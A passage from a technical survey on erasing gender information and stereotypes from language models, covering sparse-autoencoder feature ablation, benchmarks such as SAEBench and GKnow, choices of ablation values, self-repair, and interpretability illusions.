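Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT works even if nobody knows the unwanted signal in advance. The experiment is a weak test of this because the people who judged the features had set up the gender problem themselves.

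*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a forum post, argues that the biographies are too simple a test because features that respond to particular tokens, such as "she", may be enough to fix this classifier. Success here therefore doesn't prove that SAEs find anything more abstract. The objection applies more to the classifier's reliance on such words than to the biographies themselves, which Jourdan and colleagues found still reveal gender without them. Features for "he" and "she" could fix a classifier that relies on pronouns but do little for one that uses subtler cues.

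### Benchmarks for removal and steering

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, turns the SHIFT experiment into an automatic score called spurious correlation removal. A probe trained on gender labels takes the place of the person, and the test ablates the k features that contribute most to it. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the biased classifier regains:

score = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training − accuracy before)

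By this formula, SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 in the original experiment, and ablating neurons would score 0.44. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) explains that the benchmark adds the SAE's error back after the ablation and does not retrain the biased classifier. The score therefore measures whether that classifier still uses gender. An SAE could score 1 even if a new probe could read gender from the error.

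A second task, targeted probe perturbation, measures specificity. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it for groups of four classes, with one probe per class. The test ablates the features that matter most to one probe, then subtracts the average drop in the other three probes' accuracy from the drop in that probe's accuracy. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 20 points and the others' by an average of 3, the score is 17 points. Ablating every feature would score close to zero because it would damage all four probes.

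*AxBench* (2025) compares SAEs with other methods of steering, which means pushing a model's answers towards a chosen concept, and reports that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. According to Zhu and colleagues, one method that can beat SAEs steers along the difference between two class means, which is the direction that mean projection removes. They report that their SAE with negative strengths matches or even surpasses this method.

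Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. When they used labelled examples to select and describe the features, SAEs performed almost as well as LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The SAEs' weaker results in AxBench were therefore at least partly due to the choice of features rather than the dictionary. But someone with labelled examples of gender can also compute the mean difference in seconds, without an SAE. The SAE has a clearer advantage where labels can't separate gender from profession, as in the SHIFT experiment.

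Neither result settles how well SAEs remove a concept. A researcher can steer a model towards a concept by finding one feature that promotes it, but has to find all such features, including the "Lily" features, to erase the concept.

### Steering features to reduce bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) studied 29 features related to social bias by turning them up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model than Pythia-70M. Steering sometimes had off-target effects, changing the model in ways the feature's description did not suggest. In the most encouraging result, steering a feature related to neutrality reduced bias on nine social dimensions without making the text worse.

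One of the features had the label "gender bias awareness". Durmus et al. (2024), in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, show how Claude completed "I asked the nurse a question, and" at different steering strengths. Without steering, some of its continuations used "she" and one used "he". The label describes the kind of text on which the feature is active. Discussion of gender bias is different from the association that makes a model call a nurse "she", so there was little reason to expect this feature to control that association.

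*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that in another model, Phi-3 Mini, turning up features for refusing harmful requests also made the model refuse harmless ones and lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model refused none of the questions in those tests, so the extra refusals can't explain the lower scores.

Ablation should do less damage than this kind of steering. A feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a normal value for it, whereas strongly amplifying a feature can push an activation far outside its usual range.

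### The same feature in several languages

In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) ablated features one at a time on a larger scale, using four sets of SAEs for three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. To find candidates, they gave a model ambiguous questions, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson had trouble with a phone, and looked for the features that differed most between the stereotyped answer and the other one. They did this for six categories, including gender, age and disability, then measured how each ablation changed the model's bias on a separate benchmark in English, Spanish and Dutch.

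Of the 139 features with a published description, 123 had one that matched the category the researchers had selected them for. For gender, 8 concerned pronouns, 14 nouns such as "women", and 12 family roles such as "mother". These came from many layers, so they are not simply one feature that split. But they show how many features a researcher would have to consider, and some of them carry factual information about gender that the model needs.

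The effects were much less orderly:

| SAEs | Active features per token | Features tested | Stable across languages | Ablations that reduced bias | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Scope | 50 | 535 | 18% | 62.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-Scope | about 158 | 744 | 6% | 58.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Multi | about 26,893 | 702 | 6% | 50.6% | 4.3% |
| Llama-Multi | about 10,827 | 499 | 7% | 43.4% | 1.8% |

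Many ablations made the bias worse. Tumurchuluun and colleagues had expected effects in both directions, because a feature that distinguishes the two answers may support the stereotype or counteract it. On average, ablations increased disability bias with Llama-Scope and reduced it with Gemma-Scope.

If the ablations had no effect, about 2.5% of cases would still show a significant reduction in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Only Llama-Scope is clearly above that rate. In the two multilingual sets, more than ten thousand features are active on each token, which may be why removing one of them changes so little, although the sets also differ in other ways.

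To measure stability, the researchers divided the spread of a feature's effects across languages by their average size, and called the feature language-agnostic if the result was below 0.5. For example, effects of −0.30, −0.25 and −0.20 in the three languages give about 0.2, while effects of −0.30, 0 and 0 give more than 1. Only 6% to 18% of features passed, so a researcher who checks an edit only in English has little reason to trust it in Spanish. Some of this instability is probably noise, because when a feature has almost no effect, random variation between languages is large compared with the average.

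No feature had stable effects across categories. This is not necessarily a problem for switching off gender, because the ideal feature would affect only gender and so would not have stable effects across categories either. But it does mean that a single "stereotype" feature is unlikely to switch off every kind of bias.

Two aspects of the design make the effects hard to interpret. The ablation replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, without adding back the reconstruction error. If the baseline was the untouched model, part of each measured change comes from the missing error rather than the feature. The researchers also removed only one feature at a time, and they acknowledge that redundant features could hide each other's effects.

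### Training the dictionary a second time

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed leads to different features. The effect of ablating a "female" feature may therefore depend on the SAE as well as on the model. Li (2026) tested this in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* on two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn each patch of a picture into a vector.

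Li trained five SAEs on the same layer with different seeds and paired each feature in one with a partner in another so that the paired vectors agreed as closely as possible overall. Li then ablated a feature and its partner separately and compared how the encoder's output changed on new images. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half as large as the first change.

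| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Passed with a weighted mix of all the other SAE's features | 345 | 1,104 | 1,852 |
| Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

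These passes were not due to chance. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, and none passed when the second SAE had random vectors that stayed fixed during training.

Splitting, where one feature in the first SAE becomes several in the second, is not the main cause of the failures. If it were, a weighted mix of the second SAE's features should have reproduced the original feature's effect, but allowing such a mix added only a few passes. Dictionary size did matter. In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features but only 41% with 6,144, in the setting that Li had used to develop the test.

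Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still do different things, because they may be active on different parts of the image. Li measures how far apart their contributions are at the edited layer with

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two vectors, ρ measures how well the strengths of the two features agree from token to token, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.98 and r = 1, the result is 0.14 if ρ is 0.95, but 0.63 if ρ is 0.7. Li predicts that a pair will pass if the result is at most 0.25, and this was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

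Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and more data might make the SAEs agree better. Li also could not tell whether features that pass keep the same meaning in the other SAE, because the available image labels covered too few features. A similar check for a "female" feature in a language model would be to train a second SAE, ablate the closest match and see whether this changes the model's choice of pronouns in the same way as ablating the original.

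## Choosing an "off" value, and how the rest of the network responds

Zero is a normal value for an SAE feature, but the network may never produce a value of zero along a direction in the residual stream. Suppose activations have a coordinate of about 10 along the gender direction u for texts about men and about 14 for texts about women. The difference of 4 carries the gender information, and the rest is an offset that all texts share. Projecting out u sets the coordinate to zero, which removes the offset too.

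An affine edit moves the coordinate to a chosen value b instead:

x' = x − (x·u − b)u

With b = 0, this is the ordinary projection. With b = 12, the midpoint, every activation moves by only 2. Two other common choices are mean ablation, which uses the average over a sample of texts, and resample ablation, which copies the value from another text picked at random. In a sample where 80% of the texts are about men, the four options do this:

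| "Off" value | New coordinate | Change for men | Change for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | −14 |
| Sample mean | 10.8 | +0.8 | −3.2 |
| Resample | 10 (80% of the time) or 14 | 0 or +4 | −4 or 0 |
| Midpoint | 12 | +2 | −2 |

A newly trained probe does equally well after zeroing, mean ablation and the midpoint edit, because the three sets of edited activations differ only by a constant. But the choice of b affects the later layers, because their weights are fixed. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, 8 − c), where c is the coordinate along u. It outputs 0 for every natural text, because c is always at least 8, but after zeroing it outputs 8 for all of them. If the model's answers then change, a researcher can't tell whether the cause is the missing gender information or this neuron's new output.

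LEACE avoids the offset problem because it leaves the average activation unchanged. But the average in this sample is 10.8, so the later layers receive a value more typical of a text about a man than one about a woman. The midpoint, 12, is equally far from both groups, but it is an unusual value if coordinates cluster tightly around 10 and 14. MANCE, the nonlinear eraser, limits the size of its steps to avoid producing unusual activations.

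### The constant that does the least damage

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the damage from losing information about the input, and only this part measures how much the model relied on the component. Spoofing is the damage from inserting false information, which may make the model process a text about a woman as if it were about a man, or process it in a way that never occurred in training.

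Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average. Gradient descent finds this constant, usually starting from the component's mean output. No replacement that is independent of the input can change the predictions less on average. This includes random replacements, whose average effect is an average over constants that each change the predictions at least as much as the best one.

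Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or MLP layer, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zeroing, 17.7% of the loss from resampling and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information, so they attribute the extra loss from the other three to spoofing. On this account, the inserted zero, rather than the missing information, caused almost nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

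However, I don't think the optimal constant is a good "off" value for gender, because it preserves the model's usual predictions, including its stereotypes. If most of the sample texts are about nurses, for whom the model predicts "she", the constant that changes the predictions least will probably be close to the feminine value. Optimal ablation is better for measuring how much a component matters than for making a model neutral.

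### Self-repair

Even with a well-chosen value, switching off a component may change the output by less than the component was contributing. In 2022, Wang and colleagues noticed this in GPT-2 small, also with prompts about pairs of names. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name, "backup" heads did some of the copying.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers responds when one layer is ablated. Using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each remaining layer added directly to the score of the model's top answer. In one example, after they ablated the attention half of layer 18, the attention half of layer 20 contributed substantially more than before.

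Late MLP layers responded differently. They often lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Compensation tracked the size of the loss most closely at layer 23, where the size of the loss explained 92% of the variance in compensation. This model was trained without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected was the cause of backup heads.

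Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct contribution to that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

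Self-repair appeared in many of the later layers of these models, but on average it restored only part of the head's contribution. The amount varied between tokens, from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head.

One cause was normalisation. Before a transformer scores the possible next tokens, it divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S is the size before the ablation and S' the size after it, and no later component responds, then:

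change in score = (S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, because the 2% difference in size offsets more than half of the loss.

For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the residual stream shrank in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. Zeroing another head could raise the correct word's score, even though that head had also been raising it. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zeroing, or suggest holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation. They give about 30% as a rough estimate of the share due to normalisation, but describe it in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the head's direct contribution.

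Another cause was neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score of "she" and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can produce much of this effect. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron offset 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the most responsive neurons differed from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

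Rushing and Nanda also suggest, more speculatively, that several heads can perform the same task, and that a later head performs it if the residual stream still contains a signal that the task needs doing. If this happens with gender, another head could still use the cue in "nurse" after the head that usually supplies the pronoun's gender is ablated.

### Compensation that was already there

Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, preprint, October 2026) argues that it does have one: the compensating parts always oppose the signal, even in the intact model, and an ablation just removes what they oppose. A full deletion can't distinguish this from a backup that activates only when the signal is removed, because it measures the response at only one level of ablation.

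They therefore varied the signal gradually. They paired each text with one of the opposite class and set a neuron to different values on the line between its two natural ones. The remaining signal, or dose, is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where v is the new value, m is the midpoint of the pair, and Δ is the partner's value minus the text's own. A dose of 1 leaves the text's own value in place, 0 is the midpoint, and −1 is the partner's value.

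In the example with 10 and 14, setting the coordinate to 12 gives every text a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a text about a woman a dose of 2 × 12/(−4) = −6 and a text about a man a dose of +6. Zeroing therefore gives every text a masculine signal six times the usual strength, rather than removing the signal. Mean ablation, which sets the coordinate to 10.8, gives doses of −0.6 and +0.6 respectively.

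Ahmad and colleagues report that a later part's contribution changes along a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes when the signal is at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If γ is negative, the part is a counterweight. Suppose the original neuron, the core, contributes 4λ to the model's preference for "she", and a counterweight has own = 1 and γ = −2:

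| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing the signal lowers the total from 3 to 1, so the core appears to have contributed 2 when it actually contributed 4. The counterweight switches from opposing "she" to supporting it, although it still responds to the signal by the same rule. The remaining preference of 1 comes from gender information that reaches the counterweight by another route, so this model still uses gender after the core has lost it.

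The experiments tested versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether a statement is true or false, not on inferring gender. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect. Of 81 later neurons and other directions that the core neurons could reach, 68 responded reliably to the dose, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 reinforcing the signal. Ahmad and colleagues had picked candidates that promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere.

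They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance there, depending on the model. This is evidence against a reserve that stays inactive until most of the signal is gone, but many other smooth curves would also fit well between points this close together. Beyond −1 the response levelled off, and the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and 1, so it can't be used to correct the result of an ablation at a dose of 6.

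Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The difference may come from the type of edit, since replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar text doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, on the name-pair task, seven of the ten heads that the edit could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence for the explanation in the case where researchers first saw self-repair, but the explanation would need testing on more tasks before anyone could use it to interpret a gender ablation.

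### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. The opposite error is also possible, where an edit changes the output as intended but acts through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate it with a tiny network. For an input x, its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

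0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries information to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero, though it would affect the output if it weren't.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units, which don't normally affect the output. For inputs 1 and 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the coordinate along v from input 5 to input 1 changes the hidden values for input 1 to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit would also give 5. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the edit transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which the network had never used.

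The same thing can happen when someone tries to switch a concept off. If an affine edit moves both coordinates along v to their midpoint, the hidden values become (2, 1, 1) and (4, −1, 5). The output is now 3 in both cases, but the information is still in the hidden values. The third unit is 1 in one case and 5 in the other, and the second unit cancels the difference.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, also with pairs of names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction such that copying the coordinate along it from one text to another changes the answer as intended. They applied DAS to the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The MLP's output doesn't depend on at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of its neurons' activations, so the activations can contain a lot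 of information that varies but isn't used.

| What they copied between prompts | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
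| The same, after a similar removal | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The removal in the third row took away most of the MLP direction's effect, but a similar removal took away little of the residual stream direction's effect. Copying all the MLP neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, while copying one direction among them cut it almost in half. In the residual stream, copying the learned direction worked about as well as copying the whole stream, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in any MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging information through the residual stream. They also use such directions to explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact that the layer doesn't store.

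Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. In the tiny network, the third unit is the right one. But part of it has no effect on the output, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. With this part removed, copying from input 5 to input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer. They also note that the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

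The objection to the test seems right to me, but it doesn't explain why one direction had a large effect when the whole MLP had almost none. A low rate of flipped answers isn't decisive either, because several components may contribute to the preference for one answer, and each may shift it too little to flip the answer alone.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use that comparison with the whole as their standard. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of copying all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the tiny network, copying along (1, 1, 0) changes the output by 4, along (1, −1, 0) by −4, and along the third unit by 4, for a total of 4, which is also the effect of copying the whole activation.

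DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. For film reviews in a small Qwen model, the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess across fourteen models by changing only the training objective, training the direction to match the whole activation's effect. The gender direction that changes pronouns the most may therefore not be the one the model uses. Mean projection and linear probes don't select for a large effect on the output, so they avoid this bias.

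### Checking whether an edited activation is natural

Keeping each coordinate within its usual range doesn't guarantee a natural activation. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give the example of activations that fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. They found that activations shifted away from natural ones when using mean differences, SAE reconstructions and DAS.

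Such a shift is harmless to many conclusions if later layers don't respond to it, but "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by adding a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. The penalty reduced the shift in a 7-billion-parameter model without making DAS less accurate, but it doesn't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

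*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how often edits use hidden pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that".

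When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the gender task came mainly from those pathways. On GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%. Two common measures of how far an edited activation lies from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting these false successes on the gender task. If anything, the edits that used a planted pathway were closer to natural activations.

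Liu and Chen's own test forces each neuron in later layers back into the range it has on natural texts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their usual range, but often failed when only the combination of their values was unnatural. No version of the test was reliable for gender in GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-7B.

The planted pathways show that DAS will use a hidden pathway if one exists, but they don't show that ordinary models have many. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful edits did in one test of subject–verb agreement, in which Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. These figures don't count edits that work through pathways whose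 neurons all stay within their usual range.

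## Removing the stereotype without removing the fact

An edit can keep activations natural and still remove too much, because "gender" covers several things that a model should treat differently. After "My sister said that", the next pronoun should be "she", because being female is part of what "sister" means. After "Mary said that", "she" is likely but not certain. After "The nurse said that", the text gives no reason to prefer either pronoun, so a preference for "she" is a stereotype. Gender is also part of German grammar, so someone translating "the doctor" has to write "der Arzt" or "die Ärztin", even if the English sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

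Bolukbasi and colleagues could protect "sister" by listing the words to leave alone, because each word had its own vector. A language model processes "sister" and "nurse" with the same neurons and attention heads. Whether an edit can remove the stereotype and keep the fact depends on where in the model it acts. Suppose a late neuron raises the score of "she" whenever earlier layers have added a feminine component for the subject, and its activation is 1 for "sister" and 0.4 for "nurse". Zeroing this neuron removes its effect on the score for both words. Changing the earlier layer that adds the feminine component for "nurse" would leave "sister" alone.

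### Sorting prompts into facts and stereotypes

*GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how far factual and stereotyped gender share the same parts of a model. Each prompt has a subject that suggests a gender and an expected answer that matches it. Subjects and answers come from five categories: pronouns, explicit gender words ("woman"), names, nouns with gender in their meaning ("sister"), and stereotyped jobs or traits ("nurse", "nurturing"). The subject and answer always come from different categories, which gives 20 types of prompt.

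A prompt counts as stereotypical if its subject or answer is a stereotype. Eight of the 20 prompt types are stereotypical, including "The nurse is nice, isn't" with the answer "she", and "She is a" with the answer "nurse". The other 12 count as factual. They include prompts with names, although Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that a name can be misleading.

The experiments used 6,992 of the full benchmark's 91,490 prompts. The main results cover only prompts whose answer is a pronoun or an explicit gender word, because the models gave very low probabilities to any particular name or job.

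### Shared circuits

Veloso and Schütze looked for circuits in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. For each type of prompt, they wanted the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. They scored the connection from component u to component v with

score = (u′ − u) × average of ∂L/∂v

Here u is the sending component's output on the original prompt, and u′ is its output when the subject has the opposite gender. The gradient ∂L/∂v measures how fast the model's result on the task changes with the input to v. The method averages this gradient over five points between the two versions of the prompt.

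Averaging helps detect redundant components, such as the two heads in the earlier example with min(1, a + b), which plain gradient attribution misses. If both contributions rise evenly from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 at two of the five points and 0 at the other three. The average is 0.4, so the method detects both heads.

Veloso and Schütze then tested each circuit on the other types of prompt. The table shows how much of Llama's performance a circuit preserved on its own type of prompt, and how much the circuit for the other kind of subject preserved:

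| Prompt and answer | Own circuit | Other circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "Sister", pronoun | 88% | 87% ("nurse" circuit) |
| "Nurse", pronoun | 89% | 75% ("sister" circuit) |
| "Sister", gender word | 81% | 83% ("nurse" circuit) |
| "Nurse", gender word | 80% | 71% ("sister" circuit) |

The circuit for naming the gender of stereotyped subjects also preserved all of the model's performance on a purely factual task, naming the gender that goes with a pronoun such as "she". The circuit found with the factual task's own prompts preserved 91%. Veloso and Schütze note that this can happen because they selected each circuit for its performance on one task, not for being the best at it.

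Some overlap is unsurprising, because both tasks end in a choice between the same words. The method also adds some overlap. For a prompt about a nurse, the opposite-gender version replaced "nurse" with an explicitly gendered word, so the resulting circuit had to carry that word's factual gender as well as the stereotype. Circuit size may matter too, since each circuit included as many connections as it took to reach 80%, and a larger circuit is more likely to contain connections that another task uses. These results are good evidence that the tasks share parts of the network, but they don't rule out separate parts earlier in it.

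### Zeroing the neurons behind a stereotype

The ablation experiment is more direct. Veloso and Schütze first scored each MLP neuron using integrated gradients. They raised the neuron's activation from zero to its natural value in 20 steps, averaged the gradient of the expected answer's probability over these steps, and multiplied the average by the natural value. They then zeroed the 50 neurons that scored highest on prompts about the gender of stereotyped subjects.

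The results compare three possible answers: the expected one, the one with the opposite gender, and a neutral one ("they" or "person"). The percentages are shares of these three, not of all the words the model could produce.

| Model and prompts | Expected | Opposite gender | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | 67.7% → 47.0% | 28.9% → 23.8% | 3.4% → 29.2% |
| Llama, factual | 91.5% → 79.9% | 7.2% → 12.4% | 1.3% → 7.8% |
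| Olmo, stereotypical | 63.7% → 56.3% | 26.6% → 31.1% | 9.7% → 12.6% |
| Olmo, factual | 90.1% → 82.8% | 8.0% → 13.5% | 2.0% → 3.7% |

The ablation reduced the stereotype. In Llama, most of the change went to the neutral answer, which is sensible for a nurse. But the correct factual answer also lost 12 points in Llama, and in Olmo it lost as much as the stereotyped answer did. Llama was right on every factual prompt before the edit and on 89.6% of them afterwards, and about half of the new errors had the wrong gender. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama had no measurable effect.

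The damage depends heavily on the value used to switch the neurons off. Setting the same 50 neurons to their mean instead of zero did less damage in Llama, where the stereotyped answer lost 6.1 points and the factual one lost 3.3. It did far more damage in Olmo, where the losses were 13.9 and 32.5 points.

Ablation also disrupted grammar. Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons for stereotyped pronoun prompts in Olmo and counted the parts of speech among the ten most likely next words. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. Part of the apparent loss of gender therefore came from the model becoming less likely to produce any pronoun.

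In Llama, 57 of the 100 highest-scoring neurons for the gender of stereotyped subjects were also among the top 100 for words like "sister"; in Olmo, 76 were. To avoid disrupting factual answers, Veloso and Schütze tried zeroing 50 neurons in Llama that scored highly only on the stereotypical prompts. The factual answer rose slightly, from 91.5% to 91.8%, but the stereotyped answer also rose, from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's preferred answer never changed.

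This suggests that the neurons with the most influence on the stereotype also influence the fact. It is weaker evidence that no separate neurons exist. The neurons left after excluding the shared ones have lower scores, so their small effect may only mean that 50 of them were too few.

### How a benchmark can miss the damage

Many researchers measure stereotypes with StereoSet, whose items offer three versions of a sentence. One example is that girls tend to be more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys. The stereotype score (SS) is how often the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, ideally 50%. The language modelling score (LMS) is how often it prefers a meaningful version to the unrelated one, ideally 100%. A combined score multiplies them:

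combined score = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The combined score does not measure whether a model still associates "sister" with "she". Suppose an edit leaves a model with no preference between stereotypes and their opposites, but also makes it write "he" half the time after "my sister said that". The model will still score 100, the best possible, if it avoids irrelevant words like "fish".

In Llama, zeroing the 50 neurons reduced the share of StereoSet items on which the model preferred the stereotype from 65.4% to 60.6%, and raised the share on which it preferred the opposite from 20.2% to 23.1%. The changes in average probability were not statistically significant on the 104 sentences used, though the shares alone might look like a modest success.

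DiFair, a benchmark that Zakizadeh and colleagues introduced in 2023, can show the difference. It contains sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, some with clues to a person's gender and some without. For each sentence, Veloso and Schütze compared the probabilities of the most likely masculine and feminine words. A good edit would shrink the gap between them only when there are no clues. In Llama, ablation reduced the gap from 6.5 to 2.2 points without clues and from 45.6 to 15.3 with them. Both are reductions of about two thirds, so by this measure the ablation was not specific to stereotypes.

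### The case for ablating a few neurons

The strongest results in favour of neuron ablation come from a method that selects neurons differently. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Devil is in the Neurons*, looked for neurons that affect the difference between two groups. They gave BERT and RoBERTa prompts such as "The gender of this lonely person is", then measured how each neuron changed

|P(female) − P(male)|

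as they raised its activation from zero to its natural value. A neuron that raises both words equally, perhaps because a gender word fits the sentence, gets a score of zero. A neuron that favours one word over the other gets a high score. In BERT, they found on average only 1.09 such neurons for gender.

They compared this gap-based selection with plain integrated gradients, which selects neurons that matter for either word. They also tested FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained on text altered to counter stereotypes. Each cell below gives the stereotype score and then the language modelling score:

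| Model | Before | Gap-based selection | Plain selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.9 / 87.3 | 52.8 / 86.6 | 51.0 / 31.5 |
| RoBERTa | 62.5 / 91.7 | 57.4 / 91.4 | 53.8 / 30.6 |
| FairBERTa | 58.6 / 91.9 | 53.4 / 91.1 | 52.3 / 37.4 |

Zeroing the neurons chosen by the gap-based method removed 40% to 60% of the excess preference for stereotypes, with less than one point of damage to language modelling. Zeroing those chosen by plain integrated gradients severely damaged the models. *GKnow* used this second method, so some of the damage it measured may come from a poor choice of neurons.

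But Liu and colleagues evaluated the edited models only on StereoSet, so they would not have caught a loss of factual gender. Their method of selecting neurons doesn't prevent such a loss either. A neuron that favours "female" whenever the subject is feminine would score highly, and it might also favour "female" when the subject is "sister". None of the prompts used to select neurons specifies the person's gender, so the score can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to stereotypes from one that also responds to factual gender. In BERT, 55.7% of the neurons that Liu and colleagues found, across all their social categories, were in the last layer. A neuron that close to the output may well respond to gender from any source.

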